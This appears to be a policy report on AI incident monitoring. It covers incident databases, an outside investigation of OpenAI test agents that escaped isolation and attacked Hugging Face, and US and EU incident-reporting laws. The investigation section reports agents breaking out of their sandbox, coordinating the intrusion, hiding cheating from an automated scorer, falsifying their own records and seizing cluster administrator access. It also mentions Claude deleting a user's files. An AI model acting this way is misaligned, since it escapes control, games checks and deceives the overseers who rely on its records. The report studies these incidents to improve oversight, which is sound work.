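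An incident that the OECD listed in November 2026 shows how much of the form can be filled in from a press report. During a routine editing task, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were later recovered. The table gives the answers that the monitor's entry supports and marks mandatory questions with asterisks.

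| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title and description* | Claude deleted lecture notes and a syllabus during an editing task |
| How the AI system was related* | Direct cause; user error also possible |
| Submitter* | Someone with partial knowledge of the incident |
| Supporting material* | News articles |
| Severity* | Incident |
| Type of harm* | Economic or property |
| Date and country | 9 November 2026 (perhaps the date of the coverage); United States |
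| System and version | Claude; version blank |
| Organisation | Anthropic |
| Amount of harm | One person affected; cost blank |
| Autonomy of the system | Low, with a human in the loop |
| Link to the training data or model | Blank |
| Action taken | Files recovered; any change by Anthropic blank |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank |

All the mandatory questions have an answer, although the severity is debatable. Since the files came back, one could call this a near-miss, which would make it a hazard. The blank fields are mostly details an engineer would want. "Human in the loop" suggests that Baude approved the deletion, perhaps without noticing, but the summary does not establish that Claude asked. Without the version or the steps, anyone outside Anthropic would have difficulty checking whether the fault still exists.

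Press reports often describe what happened after an incident. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for responses in 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article, and found at least one response in 6,902. However, these were responses that reporters could see, such as lawsuits, fines and public statements. Companies seldom publish details of retraining or engineering fixes, which matter more for preventing a repeat.

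### Software compared with human editors

The monitor's main advantage is probably its reach beyond the English-language press. Its 20 newest entries on 5 December included eight incidents, six of them from South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Hungary, China and Brazil. The AI Incident Database leans towards stories in English.

Models may make more mistakes in languages other than English, though. Popchanovska and colleagues used one model to extract statements from articles and a second to check 375 of them. The second model rated 87% as faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. The task differed from the monitor's, but both involve using a language model to process news.

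Duplicates are a bigger problem for the monitor than for human editors. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit filed long after an accident would therefore probably get its own entry, which the AI Incident Database's editors normally avoid. Even stories from the same day can produce duplicates. On 4 December the monitor had two entries about Bitcoin falling below $50,000 because investors feared that AI would break its encryption.

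The software also merges unrelated items. One entry combined Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and a Chinese arms company's military robots.

Some entries are false positives even under the OECD's broad definitions. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The software classified this as an incident even though it also recorded that nobody had lost any money. Under the OECD's rules, a near-miss like this is a hazard. Another supposed incident was an allegation that US commerce officials had obstructed investigations into AI chip smuggling, which they deny having done. No AI system had caused any harm, so a human editor would probably have rejected the entry. These examples don't show how common such mistakes are, and the OECD gives no error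 rate in its methodology.

A stricter filter could remove many of the weaker entries. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from news in English, Chinese and other languages that separates reports of events from general discussion of risk. An article counts as a report of an event only if it identifies an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. Tallinn's warning would presumably fail this test.

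Zhang and colleagues also match reports more carefully. For each article, their software retrieves the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar facts, such as the actors, cause and outcome. A second model then classifies each pair of reports by whether they describe the same incident. Comparing the facts separately helps because two articles about different robotaxi crashes may share most of their background paragraphs.

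Even in a database edited by people, one entry can describe many cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few described many cases at once, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of conversations rose at least five thousandfold, presumably mostly because OpenAI published a figure.

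Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend first asking how many harms occur in a given period among a defined group exposed to a defined risk. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately, and declines to answer if the evidence for either is too weak.

### How much the archives overlap

Knowing how many incidents appear in more than one archive would help estimate how many are missing from all of them. Suppose one archive has 100 incidents, another has 200, and 50 appear in both. The second archive contains half of the first one's incidents. If it also contains about half of all incidents, there are around 400 in total, including about 150 that neither archive contains. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease have gone unrecorded.

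The total number of AI incidents could be estimated from the overlap between archives, but the studies that combine archives do not report that overlap. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from a third archive, AIAAIC, but did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one. Even with a good measurement of the overlap, the estimate would probably be too low. The method assumes that being in one archive doesn't make an incident more likely to be in another, but all three archives rely on the press and will tend to miss the same incidents.

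### AIAAIC and proposals for a standard schema

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, when the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). AIAAIC's broad view of harm includes lost jobs, environmental damage and misleading marketing.

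Agarwal and Nene think this view is too broad. They object to entries on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and on industrial waste from a Microsoft one, because no AI application caused the harm. They also doubt that a lawsuit over copyright infringement in training fits the OECD's definition. They seem to be mistaken about copyright, since Perset and Aranda give almost exactly that example. The data centre entries are less clear. The OECD includes environmental harm that AI development indirectly leads to, and its monitor has listed as a hazard Norway's concerns about how much electricity data centres use. But people who accept the same definition could still disagree about whether the smog entry belongs.

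The archives' records are also hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had fields for a system's sector, technology and purpose that were missing from the AI Incident Database's basic record. AIAAIC lacked the database's summary and its field for the people harmed. Neither had fields for an incident's severity, its cause or the software version. Agarwal and Nene proposed a 30-field schema that includes all three.

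A common schema would make archives easier to compare, but it can't supply facts that the press never had. Claude's version, for example, would still be blank. Newer archives also inherit the biases of their sources. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, gets the largest share of its records from a single research site and warns that its counts reflect who publishes.

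*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) instead proposes standard contents for reports that the law would require, alongside voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reports seem more likely to fill the gaps, because the company that runs a system can check the system's version and logs.

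## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its logs in the summer of 2026, after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings, which corrected a common mistake about why the agents had attacked. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and they could pursue only the questions it had agreed to.

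### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit security flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Starting on 8 July, agents running on these models got out of that environment. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, where, according to OpenAI, they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

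METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also tried to hide their cheating from the test's automated scorer, and some falsified parts of the record of their actions.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and a day later they found the connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were soon demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

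### The terms

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed.

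OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The question was worth asking, though it also suited the company because a flawed test could take some of the blame. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied one week.

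The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have AI models read the records.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also withheld some figures and background on how it had trained the research model. At the top of the report, the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this statement, but it is more useful than unexplained gaps.

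### Two days became six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and later added about 200 more. The complete copy of the message board arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

They then tested whether they had enough transcripts by picking messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. This resembles estimating the number of missing incidents from the overlap between two archives. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

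The investigators had already asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first accepted that offer because collecting the data would take too long. After its own check gave the 30% figure, it invited them back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple search had picked out every agent that appeared to have used the board during the week. Of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and identified the likely author of six more. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could be as high as about 5%. Many transcripts also had small gaps, so METR puts its coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%.

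The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification, which they eventually found in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. If OpenAI had held the investigators to the original two days, the public report would have lacked one of its main results, and nobody outside the company would have known to ask for it.

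### What the investigators established

Their most important correction was that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged having made this mistake since the first reports. According to METR, agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task within about four hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so they could have submitted the answers.

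The correction matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would have done little about agents that already had them. That fix might have been reasonable if the agents had only wanted the answers.

The near-complete set of transcripts also let the investigators estimate how common some behaviour was. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The investigators also searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. The first set of transcripts would have been poor evidence for figures like these, because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion.

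### An AI model that investigated itself

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and three million tokens is about the length of 25 novels. The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

While preparing a chart, the model overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but METR could not rule out that it had.

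This affects some findings more than others. The count of messages is fairly safe because it comes mostly from ordinary text searches. The number of agents that attacked depends on the model's classifications, as does the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. On deception, a model sympathetic to the agents would err in their favour. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would have helped. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

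METR's defence is that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That seems right, and it means that investigators of large incidents will have to trust some model. They should probably avoid using a model that is itself under investigation.

### What stayed unknown

The terms of the investigation did not allow the investigators to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. They also could not cover what happened after 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers. Platformer notes that this was outside METR's scope and that OpenAI wrote little about it. It may be the most worrying part of the incident, because a developer that loses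 control of its own machines may also lose the means to stop its agents.

Other gaps would probably have remained even under better terms. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, but could not identify it. So it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone otherwise.

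The investigators also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the obvious experiment of putting the model in a similar situation, safely contained, to see whether it would do something worse.

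No one can be certain that the records are intact. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained permissions that might have let them edit it. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages but saw none succeed. They think tampering is unlikely, though they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. It was shorter than METR's, at 37 pages to 91, but covered a longer period (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It goes back to May, when agents in training first left messages for each other.

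OpenAI's report includes some embarrassing facts that METR's terms excluded. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and agents gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. The managers handling the response to the outage did not realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings.

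OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepted. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could".

Only OpenAI could explain the incident's causes in training. It reviewed old training runs and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings, and that both had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. This explanation is plausible and not especially flattering to OpenAI, but no outsider has been able to look for other causes in the same data.

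OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim also needs an outside check, because OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If it tested the improved version, the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an incident that nobody has seen before. METR could not assess the claim because safeguards were outside its scope.

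OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives in their accounts. In its summary, OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Further down, it acknowledges METR's main point, that most agents already had the right answer and many kept attacking because of what they expected from the scorer. Someone who read only the first statement would get roughly the mistaken view that METR corrected.

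Forlini also notes that OpenAI's technical report lacked the exact prompt the agents received, any computer code, and real examples of the agents' messages, though the public summary quotes some. METR described the instructions in general terms, saying that OpenAI told each agent to use one specific flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The exact wording would still help other companies that run the same test.

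The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation because they were not fully independent. OpenAI drew on METR's work when writing its own report, and both relied mainly on records that OpenAI held. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Hugging Face's logs are a better check, because OpenAI did not control them. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and METR's transcripts agree with Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access.

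### Who should set the terms

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, objected that the only people known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their proposal for a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The investigator could demand documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only when defined triggers were met and would be limited to the incident, and some confidential information would be legally protected.

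METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The pressure to keep a good relationship with OpenAI is probably a bigger problem than the free computing credits, which were of little use outside the investigation. The investigators can describe where a report was redacted, but readers can't tell if a sentence was softened to please OpenAI. An agency with legal powers would not need an invitation, so it would have less reason to soften its findings.

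To OpenAI's credit, it expanded the investigators' access twice when it could have stopped, and some of the resulting findings made the incident look worse. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. METR's report was public within about six weeks of the attack, whereas a new federal agency would first need an act of Congress. But a company with more to hide could have offered the same two days of access and not extended them.

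### METR's proposal for routine investigations

METR published its view of how such incidents should be investigated on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which companies would keep a systematic log of cases where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the most serious cases. It would first establish what the agents did and why, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training.

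The investigation at OpenAI met only part of this standard:

| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead or review the work | Yes, within an agreed scope |
| Access to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | By OpenAI only |
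| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to find a cause | None by the investigators |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, four weeks from agreement to publication |

METR allowed for narrower first investigations that could quickly give the public basic facts, and this was a good example. But it left out almost all of the second half of the plan, on root causes. That half may be more valuable to other developers, who need to know whether their own training methods could produce the same behaviour.

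It would also be hard to make such work routine. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Few would need close to $400,000 of computing to investigate, but someone has to decide which ones to examine closely. Under METR's plan, that decision would start from the companies' own logs. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and again in June without recognising how serious it was. A log would have helped only if someone had recorded those sightings as incidents and an outsider had been able to read them.

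## Laws that require companies to report serious incidents

METR saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI agreed to show them. Reporting laws are meant to make companies share information even when they don't want to. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California and the European Union already had such laws in force. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an overview for the think tank CEPA, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of their limits.

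### One definition in three states

California's law, SB 53, was the first in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. These "frontier developers" must report every "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds:

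- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

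A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

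The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also use this definition. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WSGR Data Advisor, two days before OpenAI's agents began to escape.

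The three states' laws differ mainly in their deadlines. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, starting either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The starting point may matter as much as the length of the deadline, because a company that sees warning signs without understanding them has arguably not discovered an incident but may already know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

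The reports can be very short. Companies must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, at least on the states' standard forms, whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of the three laws requires companies to include the cause, the model version or the logs.

The public will see even less, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, though anonymity may be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers.

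### The European rule

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Fischer and Presta summarise a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. This definition is much broader than the American one, since a single death can be enough even if nobody lost control of the model.

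The Act's deadline is "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Now; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
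| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents (four kinds) | The same | The same | Death or injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, infringed rights, serious harm to property |
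| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| What others learn | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | Anonymised yearly report from 2029 | No requirement to share lessons routinely across the industry |

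### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

Snow was clearly right about most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but nobody died or was injured, and what the agents took is very unlikely to amount to $1 billion in damage.

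The clause on deception is less clear. The agents hid their cheating from an automated scorer, and some falsified parts of their own records. METR found that they rarely tried to deceive humans, so arguably they weren't deceiving the developer, OpenAI. But OpenAI kept track of the agents partly through the scorer and those records. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

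That leaves the question of whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without instructions seems like some evidence of increased risk. But the law doesn't define how to measure the increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies.

Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the falsified records, so the state may not have had the best evidence for this clause. The emergency office later defended the law in a statement to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable as a general rule, but in this incident the company's own agents carried out the attack.

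The New York and Illinois laws would probably have made no difference, even with their shorter 72-hour deadline, because the obstacle was the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role the day after discovering it, so timing was not the problem.

It is also doubtful that the EU's definition of a serious incident covers the attack. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether the agents seriously harmed property. Fischer and Presta conclude that the attack arguably falls outside the definition. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway.

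### What the EU has done since

The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent the company a request for information. Anthropic received one too, because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, revealed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

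Fischer and Presta describe this step as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal probes could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the companies would have grounds to resist. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only in August, after the attack.

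OpenAI has reported at least one other incident to the Commission. In May, thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

The EU's AI Office has already gone further than METR's investigation in one respect, by asking about security and monitoring. OpenAI's terms kept METR from assessing its safeguards. A regulator doesn't necessarily need an incident report to investigate, however. California's Attorney General has announced an investigation of the same attack, even though state officials said OpenAI had no duty to report it.

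### Why injury is a poor trigger

Whether an escaped agent hurts anyone depends partly on luck. The same fault may lead agents to break into a company hosting AI models and steal some code, or to break into a hospital and corrupt the records doctors use to set doses. To prevent the harm at the hospital, a regulator needs to hear about the earlier code theft, but a law based on injury requires a report only once someone is hurt.

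Stolen model weights are the clearest example. The clause on weights doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model until the theft results in death or bodily injury, and by then there could be copies all over the world.

California's legislators narrowed the definition to meet opponents' concerns, limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The State of California's *Labor Code section 1107* still has a broader definition, which counts property damage from stolen model weights, but that section concerns whistleblowers and does not change what companies must report.

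The definition also excludes serious failures that don't involve a loss of control over the model. Suppose the hospital software that misread a child's weight had run on a frontier model and the mistake had killed the child. None of the three state laws would have required a report unless the mistake counted as a loss of control.

Hospital data give a rough idea of how many incidents an injury threshold leaves out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury and 82% caused none. The share of incidents that injure someone is probably even smaller for AI agents, because most agents work on computers rather than patients. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

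This makes it hard to tell whether companies are obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The state's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. If it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether companies had no qualifying incidents or failed to report the ones they had.

One argument for starting with a high threshold is that a narrow law may have been the only one that could pass, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he has an interest in saying so. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened.

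Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". This is only partly true of incident reporting. The law requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

All three laws offer a possible way around this, because they let the states designate federal rules or guidance as an alternative way for developers to comply if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, which covers control incidents whether or not anyone is hurt, might qualify. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it ignored the guidance. But few companies are likely to choose it, because it would give them a broader duty than they already have.

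### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a September brief, GovAI proposed seven changes to reporting rules in the EU and the American states. The table shows the difference each would probably have made after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Recommendation | Probable difference |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near-misses | The lack of injuries would not have ruled out a report |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | There would be no doubt that a test run counts |
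| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | Investigators would not have needed OpenAI's consent |
| Make it possible to attribute agents' actions more reliably | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had a more trustworthy copy of the agents' message board |
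| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting the warning signs in May and June |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | An outsider would have checked OpenAI's fixes, and other developers would have learned from them |

Some of this would build on existing rules. The state laws already require developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to send officials a summary, every three months by default, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover possible harms, so they can't replace reports of actual incidents.

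Preserving data seems the easiest of the seven to defend, because it costs little compared with training a model and every later investigation depends on it. Near-miss reporting and safe harbors involve harder trade-offs.

### How many near-misses?

Reports of near-misses would give regulators many more failures to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near-misses as incidents and cites an estimate that they are 300 times as common as harmful events. The hospital figures in the same paper imply only about four harmless events for every harmful one. The two numbers presumably measure different things, so how many events companies would have to report depends heavily on how a law defines a near-miss.

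A loose definition could overwhelm a regulator with reports about AI agents. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 tasks an agent tries something forbidden and a control blocks it. That company alone would have 100 near-misses a day, or about 36,500 a year, which is about a third of the number of reports NASA's aviation safety reporting system received in 2023.

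The number of reports would probably be manageable if companies reported individually the cases where an agent reaches someone else's systems, disables a safeguard or falsifies its records. For attempts that their controls blocked, companies could submit only totals. A sudden rise in those totals would still be worth knowing about.

A more serious drawback is that companies might look less hard for incidents. The duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Requiring companies to report near-misses as well would strengthen that incentive unless the law also set a minimum standard for monitoring.

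### The argument over safe harbors

A candid incident report can also be evidence against the company that wrote it, and the company's lawyers are likely to worry most about a state Attorney General seeing it. The state AI laws keep the reports from the public, but they separate reporting from punishment much less than NASA's aviation system does. Illinois requires companies to report directly to the Attorney General as well as the emergency agency. New York's office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties.

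IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that regulators should protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. The deposit has an advantage over a safe harbor because it gives developers a financial reason to report without excusing any harm they cause.

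The main objection to safe harbors is that they weaken accountability. If OpenAI had gained immunity by reporting promptly, Hugging Face might have been unable to recover the cost of the attack. Companies might also report every minor problem early, in case they later needed the protection.

Companies may also have little liability for a safe harbor to protect them from. The main US law against hacking requires intentional access to a computer, and Fischer and Presta argue that there is no clear culprit when AI agents act on their own. Civil lawsuits may therefore be one of the few remaining pressures on companies, and a broad safe harbor would remove that pressure.

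The fines for not reporting are small as well. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only developers with over $500 million in revenue can face them. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. California's legislature cut the state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. With fines this low, a company that fears a lawsuit might risk the fine rather than report an incident, which is an argument for safe harbors, higher fines or both.

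*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that one reporting system can pursue both learning and accountability, but that few do. A reasonable compromise would be for courts to refuse to admit the report as evidence but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from logs or witnesses.

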